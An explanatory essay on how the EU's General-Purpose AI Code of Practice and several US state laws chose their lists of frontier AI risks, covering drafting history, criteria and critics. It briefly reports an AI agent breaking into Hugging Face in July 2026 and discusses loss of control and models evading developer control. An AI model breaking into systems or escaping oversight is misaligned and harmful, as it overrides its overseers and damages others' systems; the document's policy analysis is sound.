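# How regulators should build and revise lists of frontier AI risks

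## What is a regulator's risk list, and what happens when something is put on it?

A risk list is a document in which a public body names dangers that somebody must study, test for or guard against. Cancer agencies keep lists of substances and occupations that can cause tumours, and governments keep lists of emergencies they plan for. The European Union's list for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

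A company about to release a new model in Europe may worry that the model might help criminals mount large cyber-attacks and that heavy use of it might damage public mental health. Cyber offence is on the list, so the company must assess it, whatever its own view of the danger. Because mental health is not on the list, the company has to consider it as a candidate but then decides for itself whether the risk is "systemic", roughly meaning large in scale and peculiar to the most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules. If the company decides that the risk is not systemic, the assessment ends there, apart from a record that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see.

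Once a risk counts as systemic, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate the risk's probability and severity, and keep monitoring it after release. In most cases it must also bring in independent testers. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The company may release the model only if it judges each risk, and all of them together, to be acceptable.

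Listing a risk removes the company's discretion at the start of this chain and a little of it at later steps. The company must define measurable tiers for a listed risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, whereas for an unlisted risk it may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. In both cases the company still makes the largest choice, since providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable (Georgetown University research centre CSET, 2025).

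Sources disagree about how much legal weight the Code carries. CSET wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also follows the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, contradicts this. According to the briefing, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can give that presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Parliament's account is safer to rely on because it is more recent and addresses the point directly.

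The Act itself binds everyone in its scope, including Meta, which had not signed the Code as of *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

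### What the law means by "systemic"

The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the Act's definitions. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Article 3 does not define "frontier", but it covers the same models with the term "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those demonstrated by the most advanced general-purpose models.

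A systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society at large. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

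The words "reasonably foreseeable" allow a regulator to list a harm that has never happened. The word "specific" ties the definition to the most advanced models, which change over time. A capability that only the best models have this year may be common in two years, and its danger would then no longer be specific to the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a risk could drop out of the legal definition even though it is no less serious than before.

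The same movement makes it hard to say which providers the rules cover. The Act presumes that a model falls under the systemic-risk rules once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years (statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that what counts as "frontier" still depends partly on the providers' own criteria.

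### Hazard and risk

People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement over lists. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short explainer from the EU's food safety agency, calls a shark in the sea a hazard and swimming with the shark a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm in some circumstances, however unlikely that harm is, so the shark is a hazard even if nobody ever enters the water. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the same shark poses a greater risk at a crowded beach than at an empty one.

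A model that can give correct, detailed help with making a pathogen is a hazard in this sense. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, how much laboratory skill the remaining steps take, and how many people would fall ill. Two companies could therefore release equally capable models that create quite different risks.

Some bodies deliberately list hazards rather than risks. The best known is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which publishes its evaluations in its Monographs series. The rules for the series, IARC (2019), call the distinction between hazard and risk "fundamental". IARC identifies an agent as a hazard based on evidence that it can cause cancer, even where the risk appears low in some settings, because low-level exposure may be widespread and exposure in many populations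 is undocumented. In 2019 the agency changed the series title from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards".

The Code mixes hazard and risk. Its four entries are called risks, and companies must estimate the probability and severity of each. But companies must define the tiers for a listed risk by what the model can do, which is closer to a measure of hazard than of exposure. They may also include risk estimates in the tiers.

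### Three jobs a list can do

The Code's list exists mainly to trigger duties. Once a risk is on it, companies that signed the Code have work to do and may have to hold a product back.

A list can also direct research and testing. The World Health Organization names priority pathogens largely so that scientists start work on vaccines and tests before an epidemic begins. Under IARC's earlier rules, the Monographs could also indicate where more research was needed. But the 2019 rules state that the programme makes no research recommendations, though its reviews still identify gaps in knowledge.

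The remaining job of a list is to inform, which is nearly all that IARC's list does. IARC reports how strong the evidence is and makes no recommendations about regulation or legislation, which it leaves to governments.

In practice these jobs overlap. National authorities use the Monographs when they decide on preventive measures, so an entry that IARC meant as information can lead to a legal limit elsewhere. Public statements can also make the status of a risk unclear. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the four specified risks as examples of what providers must address and added a fifth, threats to fundamental rights. The fifth has a different standing under the Code, though a reader of the statement would reasonably assume that all five have the same one. Fundamental rights are one of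 the broad types of risk that a company searches through, and a particular threat to them gets a full assessment only if the company finds it systemic or if it falls under one of the four entries.

What a list is used for determines how much harm a mistake does, and so how much evidence an entry needs. A regulator can raise a false alarm by listing something that proves harmless, or miss a danger by failing to list something that proves harmful. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected danger is real, *F* the harm a false alarm does, and *M* the harm that a listing would prevent if the danger is real. On average, listing does more good than harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

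Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is 99. If an entry only prompts research, the harm from a false alarm might be 1, and a suspicion of just over 1 percent justifies the entry. If the entry keeps products off the market and the harm from a false alarm is 33, the body should require a suspicion of more than 25 percent. Requiring strong proof for a research list would defeat its purpose, because the research would supply that proof. A list meant to inform can also include risks backed by weak evidence, as long as the body notes in each entry how weak the evidence is.

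A list that imposes duties does not always need strong evidence. Duties usually prevent more harm than study does, which raises *M* and brings the threshold back down, and for a catastrophe *M* may be enormous. The Code leans toward accepting weaker evidence. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that the data cannot yet fully assess, and call for extrapolation from current trends in adoption and research.

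Readers can misunderstand a list if they assume it serves a purpose it wasn't made for. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* blames IARC's work for "alarmist headlines" about shift work and very hot drinks, and objects that many of the agents on the list pose a very small cancer risk, if any. The Council is the trade association of American chemical manufacturers and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the complaint has some merit. A newspaper reader who learns that hot drinks are on a cancer agency's list will probably take this as a statement about risk. IARC's statement was about hazard, and it can be true even if the risk is small.

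### Why duties attract lobbying

The cost of a false alarm, *F*, falls on a few companies, perhaps the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs had in mind, and each can estimate what an extra round of testing or a delayed release would cost it. The harm from a miss, *M*, is spread over the public, most of whom will never hear that anybody considered the item. So the companies have good reason to pay people to argue about the wording of an entry, while hardly any member of the public does. Campaigners and firms that sell safety tests can push the other way, since campaigners gain from seeing their concern in an official document and the firms gain customers.

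A list that imposes no duties itself can still attract lobbying if others act on it. IARC forbids observers and outsiders from lobbying participants in its meetings at any time, and asks participants to report every such contact. The rule suggests that outsiders care enough about what IARC writes to try to influence it.

### Risk and salience

Lobbying and salience can both make a list match the actual risks less well. Salience is the attention that a risk gets from the public, the press, politicians or researchers, and it may differ greatly from the risk's size.

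In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Days later the European Commission announced that the rules it was now enforcing also covered risks that "have recently drawn public attention", including cybersecurity threats and AI acting outside human control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had publicly called for active enforcement, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible place to start. But she warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

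The break-in attracted attention, but it also provided evidence that an agent could do such a thing outside a laboratory, and a sensible regulator would revise its estimates. By November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Regulators can learn about an event from the answers to such questions, but not from the number of headlines. The headlines weren't needed to put cyber offence and loss of control on the Code's list either, since both had been there for a year.

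For a list to track risk, two dangers of equal probability and severity should be equally likely to appear on it, regardless of how well known they are. An item's place on the list should change only when the evidence changes, not when media coverage alone does. Where harms are frequent, outsiders can test whether a list tracks risk by comparing it with the deaths and injuries that followed.

For the worst harms from AI, regulators have no track record to check a risk list against. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 96 percent chance of not happening in four years. For one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, that figure is more than 99.9 percent. Four years of records would almost certainly look the same for both, even though the first is a hundred times as likely. A longer record would help less than it seems to, because next year's models will be more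 capable than the ones that produced it. And if listing a risk leads companies to prevent a disaster, the entry will look like a false alarm in hindsight.

That leaves the procedure to judge, and older listing bodies have procedures with decades of results. IARC classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. The US National Toxicology Program prepares a similar list, the Report on Carcinogens. The European Chemicals Agency keeps a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern". The US Environmental Protection Agency decides which chemicals already on the market it should evaluate first. A review committee under the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty, recommends long-lasting pollutants for worldwide restriction. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence advises on which substances to place under international control. The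 WHO also keeps a priority list of pathogens to steer research towards the diseases most likely to cause an emergency. The British government publishes a National Risk Register, which compares floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and other emergencies by likelihood and impact.

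## How did the EU arrive at four specified risks?

The AI Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not list them. Instead, the Code has to identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks in the EU, taking international approaches into account. The Commission's AI Office selected thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, and nine of them wrote the safety chapter.

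Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues published three drafts for public comment before the final text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Commenters had two weeks to reply. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. The final wording is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, from July 2025.

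| Version | Risks every signatory had to treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies could add more if they wished |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies had to consider a further set, including privacy, infrastructure failures and child sexual abuse material |
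| March 2025 | Four "selected" risks: cyber offence; CBRN risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Companies had to add a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| July 2025 | Four "specified" risks: CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies must search five broad types of risk and assess whatever they find to be systemic |

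### What changed inside the entries

The list changed more than the names in the table show. The manipulation entry changed most. In November it covered disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and even the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". By March the drafters had narrowed it to distorting people's decisions, particularly over a long exchange with a chatbot, in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. They gave large-scale fraud as one example and no longer mentioned elections. In July they widened it again, to the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or powerful decision-makers, and restored the mention of democratic processes. A company following these drafts would have shifted from studying its model's effect on the news in November to studying its conversations with users in March.

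The drafters narrowed the cyber offence entry. In November it covered offensive capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation", which many ordinary models have to some degree. From December it covered only capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. In March the drafters broadened the CBRN entry, which had covered only weapons attacks, to include accidents.

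Automated AI research was a separate item only in the November draft. The drafters worried that models doing AI research could speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* (2024), published on 12 December, that this was neither a risk nor a hazard in itself and could at best be a risk factor for other dangers. The drafters took much the same approach in the December draft, where they moved automated research into "loss of human oversight" and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

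A model's ability to run experiments does not harm anyone by itself, but neither does its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and the drafters kept that item by naming the harm, large-scale cyber-attacks. They could have named a harm for automated research too, such as dangerous models arriving before anyone has safeguards for them. In the July text, autonomously creating or improving AI models is one of several possible origins of loss of control, and automating AI research is one capability in a long list of risk sources. A company must therefore set measurable tiers for loss of control, but none of them has to concern automated research. How the separate entry for automated research was removed does not settle whether present evidence would justify having one.

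The drafters used the label "loss of human oversight" in one draft, then went back to "loss of control" in March because respondents had found it clearer.

### The tests printed in December

In November the drafters published a list of six risks and, in the same part of the document, asked the public which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. A month later they published ten criteria and said they had used them to create the list. They may have had working criteria in November that they had not yet written up, but an outsider cannot tell whether they used the criteria to choose the risks or wrote them afterward to fit the list.

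| Test in the December draft | What a risk needs to pass | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | It comes from what the most advanced models can do | Whether the law covers it |
| Significant impact | The harm is large | Severity |
| Reach or foreseeable effects | The impact comes from wide use, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Severity, and loosely likelihood |
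| High velocity | Harm can arrive faster than defences | Severity |
| Compounding or cascading | Harm can spread through several layers of society or technology | Severity |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can easily undo the harm | Severity |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can do great damage | Severity and likelihood |
| Coverage | Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk | Attention, and indirectly evidence |
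| Assessable by providers | Methods exist or someone can reasonably develop them | Convenience |
| Established practice | Earlier work has shown that aspects of the risk are assessable | Convenience and past attention |

The tests hardly address likelihood, and none measures how probable a harm is. Asymmetry bears on it, because a harm that one small group can cause depends on fewer people going wrong, and "reasonably foreseeable" rules out pure fantasy. The November draft included the balance of probability and severity among the features that describe a risk. That feature was removed in December, leaving only an instruction to interpret the list in light of probability and severity when in doubt.

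Anyone choosing four risks from a much larger set of candidates needs a rough idea of how likely each danger is to be real, even when the harm would be catastrophic. Otherwise, every imaginable disaster would qualify. The drafters can reasonably reply that companies estimate probability later, once a risk is on the list and they have tested the model. Those estimates help decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, but they come too late to help choose which risks to list.

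The coverage test is the one most easily swayed by how much attention a danger is getting. The drafters named four documents that could show that a danger is recognised: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report from a UN advisory body, and an OECD report on future AI risks. Scientists reviewing the evidence may mention a danger because studies convinced them, while governments negotiating a code of conduct may mention one because it was in the news that year. Such documents also draw on one another, so a danger that appears in all four may rest on a single original argument. A newly discovered danger will nearly always fail the test, because no framework can include it until its next edition.

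The drafters used recognition as a test partly because the Act requires them to consider international approaches. The test also has some value as a check on their own judgement, since a danger that four separate groups of experts have all left out may well be less serious than its advocates think.

Testing whether providers can assess a risk makes sense for a list that imposes duties, because a company can't perform an evaluation that nobody knows how to design. The drafters counted methods that someone could reasonably develop as well as those that exist. The "established practice" test is harder to justify, because a harm that companies have studied for years passes more easily than an equally serious one they have ignored. The drafters also accepted work by academics and others, which limits this problem.

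The March draft dropped all three practical tests. The drafters explained in one sentence that the considerations might change and might depend on the context of an individual company. In December they had also encouraged companies to apply the tests when looking for further risks, and their reasoning makes sense for that use, because a large laboratory and a small one would get different answers from a test of what a company can assess. The explanation is a much weaker reason to stop using the tests to choose the common list, which is the same for every company. The drafters did not say that they had reconsidered the remaining four items without the tests. International recognition survived in part, since the July text states that the choice of the four took account of international approaches.

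### Why discrimination left the list

In December the discrimination entry covered models whose built-in tendencies could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, for example when organisations use them to automate high-stakes decisions. It excluded deliberate misuse. The drafters removed the entry in March, saying they had focused the list on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also said that some of the risks they had considered, though serious, were better handled by the Act's rules for AI systems (finished products rather than the models inside them) and by EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

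The specificity test was already first among the ten criteria in December, when discrimination was on the list, so the drafters had changed their view of how to apply it. Their later view is easy to defend on the literal wording of the Act. A ten-year-old hiring algorithm can discriminate, so discrimination as such doesn't depend on the abilities of the newest models. Neither do sexual images of real people made without their consent, which fairly basic image generators can produce.

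The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had complained from the start about the balance of the list. CDT (2024) objected that the November draft neglected well-evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of theoretical safety risks "of unclear likelihood". After the March draft, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenged the legal reasoning, citing a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble that names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. CDT also argued that, under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so a widely used model can magnify an old harm enough to make it systemic.

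CDT's best evidence is research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand the dialect better. If so, at least one form of discrimination worsens as models improve, which weakens the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. But the smaller models were prejudiced too, so the research doesn't show that the harm is specific to those capabilities.

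The drafters' choices are harder to defend on consistency. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, although models much less capable than frontier ones can also persuade and manipulate. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act itself because they see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, where the term comes from, a systemic risk can bring down a whole system through the connections between its parts, and a small, widely copied component can do that. They propose judging a risk by its scale, its reversibility, how far it can cascade, and whether it does collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms. Under their framework, discrimination at scale counts as systemic whichever model causes it.

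If they are right, the drafters inherited a criterion that separates new harms from old ones, and an item's absence from the list is weak evidence of how much harm it does. The drafters could still have explained why manipulation meets that criterion. One possible argument is that better models are more persuasive in a way that changes what a campaign can achieve, but none of the four texts includes it.

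On the claim that other laws already cover the missing risks, CDT has the better of the argument, at least as both sides published it. The drafters listed the laws in half a sentence. CDT went through them:

- **The AI Act's rules for systems.** Many products built on a general-purpose model fall outside the high-risk categories. Where a product is high-risk, its maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or through technical information. A bias that comes from the underlying model can escape this duty.
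- **Data protection law.** Whether it applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
- **The Digital Services Act.** The duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only supplies models has no such duty.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it contains no duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

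None of this proves that the Code was the right place to fill the gaps. It does undercut the assumption that there weren't any.

### The dispute over "optional" risks

After March, the argument shifted to the status of risks outside the four. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In *Civil society's urgent warning*, they protested that the draft had reduced fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary matters. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a commentary on the same draft, calls the range of optional risks "shockingly broad".

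The critics' word "optional" was a slight exaggeration. Under the March draft, a company had to select any further systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' note beside the list described risks that providers "may choose to assess", which lends some support to the critics' reading. The company would also have decided whether a risk met both conditions.

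The letter's signatories said that outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had picked. They said firms building products on a model could find it harder to get information about risks the model's maker had not selected, and would have to deal with harms that began upstream. They also said that, in a separate letter in March, representatives of the EU institutions that negotiated the Act had rejected the drafters' narrow reading of "systemic risk".

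The signatories feared that the chairs were under great pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign it, which may help explain why the list took this shape. They quote an explanatory page in which the chairs describe making compliance "as easy as possible" through a framework that "many companies are already using". They add that only one of the company frameworks cited on that page aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.

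Hugging Face had suspected something similar in December 2024. Several large developers had already published safety plans on the same topics as the draft list, and Hugging Face reasoned that those topics would appeal to drafters who needed the companies' agreement. The "established practice" test and the quoted explainer both fit that account but don't prove it, because the companies and the drafters may have chosen the same dangers after reading the same research. Convenience for companies was an acknowledged aim of the framework, but the drafters published no reasoning that would let anyone separate its influence on the list from that of evidence.

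Hugging Face wanted a very different list from the one the civil society groups wanted. It thought the drafters were missing the most likely route to large-scale harm: careless commercial deployment. It warned, for example, that flawed AI-written code in critical systems could cause an outage as large as the one caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. It proposed organising the list by how harm happens, with categories for unsuitable deployment in critical settings, information-security problems that arise from scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper.

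In *EU AI Act* (2025), its response to the March draft, Hugging Face called cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks and asked the drafters to move the other three to the secondary list, at least until the next review. It saw no convincing evidence that the best models' performance played a major part in misinformation, and it considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that without an agreed way to test for these risks, rich companies could produce something that looked like an assessment, but small and open developers could not.

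Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models and small developers, but its point about testing still holds, because requiring tests without an accepted method rewards companies for appearing diligent. Its view of loss of control is now harder to defend. Sixteen months after it wrote those words, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems. If the drafters had taken its advice, companies would have had no automatic duty to assess loss of control at the time of the break-in.

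The critics shared one complaint, that the drafters were favouring remote dangers over documented ones. In December, Hugging Face had said that cyber offence and discrimination were the two items based on more specific accounts of harm, though it had doubts about how to measure either in a model. Three months later, the drafters removed discrimination and kept the other items.

### What companies must do under the final text

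The secondary list changed again before July. In late June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that companies had received a new version with broader risk categories, which now included fundamental rights and democratic processes.

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, a company builds its set of systemic risks from an open search and the mandatory list.

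1. **Compile candidates.** The company writes a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types in Appendix 1: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, privacy, damage to the environment, child sexual abuse material and, new since March, public mental health and concentration of power. It also has to consider general research, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.
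2. **Analyse them.** The company looks at the nature of each candidate and at its possible sources. The appendix lists 37 sources, such as the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to discriminate, weak security and the number of users.
3. **Decide which are systemic.** Three characteristics from the Act's definition are essential: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact and spread at scale. Six others merely contribute: growth with capability, growth with reach, speed, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetry.
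4. **Add the four specified risks.** The company includes them whatever the search turned up.

A company has to consider discrimination, because the appendix names it, but can then rule it out. Suppose that many employers are going to use a new model to rank job applicants. A tendency toward bias and a large number of business users both count as sources of risk, and the harm grows with reach. A very widely used model might well have a significant impact and pass its bias on to many products. The company can still point out that older models also discriminate, conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop there. Wide reach doesn't change that result, because reach is only a contributing characteristic.

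The drafters have already decided that companies must address manipulation, so a company that ran the same search on it could not use the same argument to rule it out, even though older models can also write propaganda. A company must likewise address the CBRN risk for a model it believes is useless at chemistry, although it can save some effort by showing that the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process.

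Whether a risk is listed also affects how a company decides what level of it is acceptable. In December the drafters wanted companies to set risk tiers for every risk they identified, on a scale comparable between companies where possible. In March they made tiers compulsory only for the four selected risks, because respondents had said that tiers might not suit other risks, and they dropped the common scale. Their example of a tier for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts.

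The July text kept tiers compulsory for the four specified risks and made them the normal method for other systemic risks, except where they are unsuitable. Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers, not for those judged by other criteria.

Tiers based on capabilities suit some risks better than others. Cyber offence divides fairly naturally into levels of increasing capability. The December draft described discrimination in terms of a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and these don't form levels in the same way. The final text lets companies include propensities in their tiers, but only in addition to capabilities. Companies would have found it awkward to write tiers for discrimination if it had stayed on the list.

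The critics won some changes. The open search now starts from the five types in the Act's own definition, so a company must examine fundamental rights even if it sees no reason to. Samwald and colleagues also added reach to the contributing characteristics, as CDT had urged. They put capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of risk. The company must describe its search in a report to the AI Office, which can challenge the search if it was careless.

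But the specificity test that CDT objected to remains, now as an essential characteristic, and discrimination did not return to the list. Outside evaluators still test only for the risks that the company has identified. The reporting rule requires the company to justify the risks it reports as systemic, but doesn't expressly require it to explain why it rejected each of the other candidates. Hugging Face gained less than CDT did, because all three items it wanted to move stayed on the mandatory list.

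In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs spoke of difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They urged the Commission to declare that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They had therefore kept to their reading of the Act, even though they had widened the search for risks.

The AI Office also suggested, in a note in the December draft, that the list and some of the criteria might fit better in its own guidelines than in the Code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign. The list stayed in the Code, so a company that refuses to sign has not promised to treat these four risks as systemic, though the Act still requires it to assess systemic risks. The drafters acknowledged in March that even signatories would have to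 sign any updated version before it bound them. Official guidelines would presumably have avoided both problems, but they would have given the Commission sole control of the wording.

### What the drafters did not publish

The drafters received 427 submissions to a consultation that closed in September 2024, before there was a draft, then 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. They also held workshops with providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

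These figures measure participation but not what respondents said about any item. The drafters often attributed a change to "stakeholder feedback" without saying how many respondents wanted it or who they were. They explained restoring the name "loss of control" this way. They gave only their own legal reasoning for the much larger decision to remove discrimination from the list, so it isn't clear whether many respondents had asked for it.

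Unlike many regulators' documents, the drafts include short notes, after most parts, on what the drafters changed and why. Nearly everything known about their reasoning comes from these notes. The July text has no such notes on the list, so there is no published explanation of the last round of changes, including the return of democratic processes to the manipulation entry.

None of the four texts contains an estimate of how probable or severe any of the listed risks is, a summary of the studies behind it, or an account of the candidates that the drafters rejected. According to Hugging Face, a set of questions and answers that accompanied the March draft cited research to support listing loss of control as a risk, most of it from commercial AI developers. Hugging Face thought this research had marginal value because outsiders could not inspect the systems involved. The drafters may have had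 a good reply, and they may have weighed a great deal of evidence in private.

The gap will matter most at the first review, which the chairs wanted within about two years. If a reviewer then finds little sign that better models make manipulation campaigns more effective, they would want to know why the drafters kept the entry in 2025 before deciding whether it should stay. The drafters may have had evidence that Hugging Face overlooked, they may have thought a weak suspicion was enough to list so large a harm, or they may have kept the entry because companies were already testing for it. Each reason would call for a different decision, and the reviewer could not tell from the published texts which is true.

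## How have other governments and researchers drawn up their lists?

American states have since written similar risks into law, with less explanation than the EU's drafters, who attached notes to their drafts. California was the first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law lists the risks within its definition of a single term, "catastrophic risk", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

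A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
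- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. As in the EU, developers set their own capability thresholds.

The law's definition covers only harm from a "single incident". For example, it wouldn't apply if a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time over a year, even though that is four times the death threshold. The cyberattack pathway, as worded, also leaves out a criminal gang that directs a model through an attack step by step, because the gang is supervising the model. The EU's cyber offence entry has no such limit.

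One better-designed exclusion lets developers disregard information only if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes frontier models. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by pointing out that a rival's model produces the same thing. Under the EU's definition, by contrast, a danger could stop being "systemic" once ordinary models posed it too.

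The statute gives no basis for the number 50. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft put the figure at more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis put it at more than 50. The change could matter for a chemical release in one building, though hardly for an engineered pandemic. The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and cite testimony from hearings and a report on frontier AI policy that the governor commissioned. They don't explain why the list includes those dangers and not others.

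### How California's wording reached two more states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The scenarios it covered included CBRN weapons and models that commit crimes without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the lawmakers compromised by replacing much of it. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

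The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds, pathways and exclusions as SB 53. In both, the legislature opens by declaring that its state leads the world in AI, thanks in part to its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's lawmakers copied California's conclusion but left out the little evidence cited in California's findings, namely the expert report and the hearings.

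Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the state senate adopted four amendments on 21 May and that both houses had finished with the bill by 29 May. Legislators could adopt another state's definition in those eight days, but they could hardly investigate whether it covered the right dangers.

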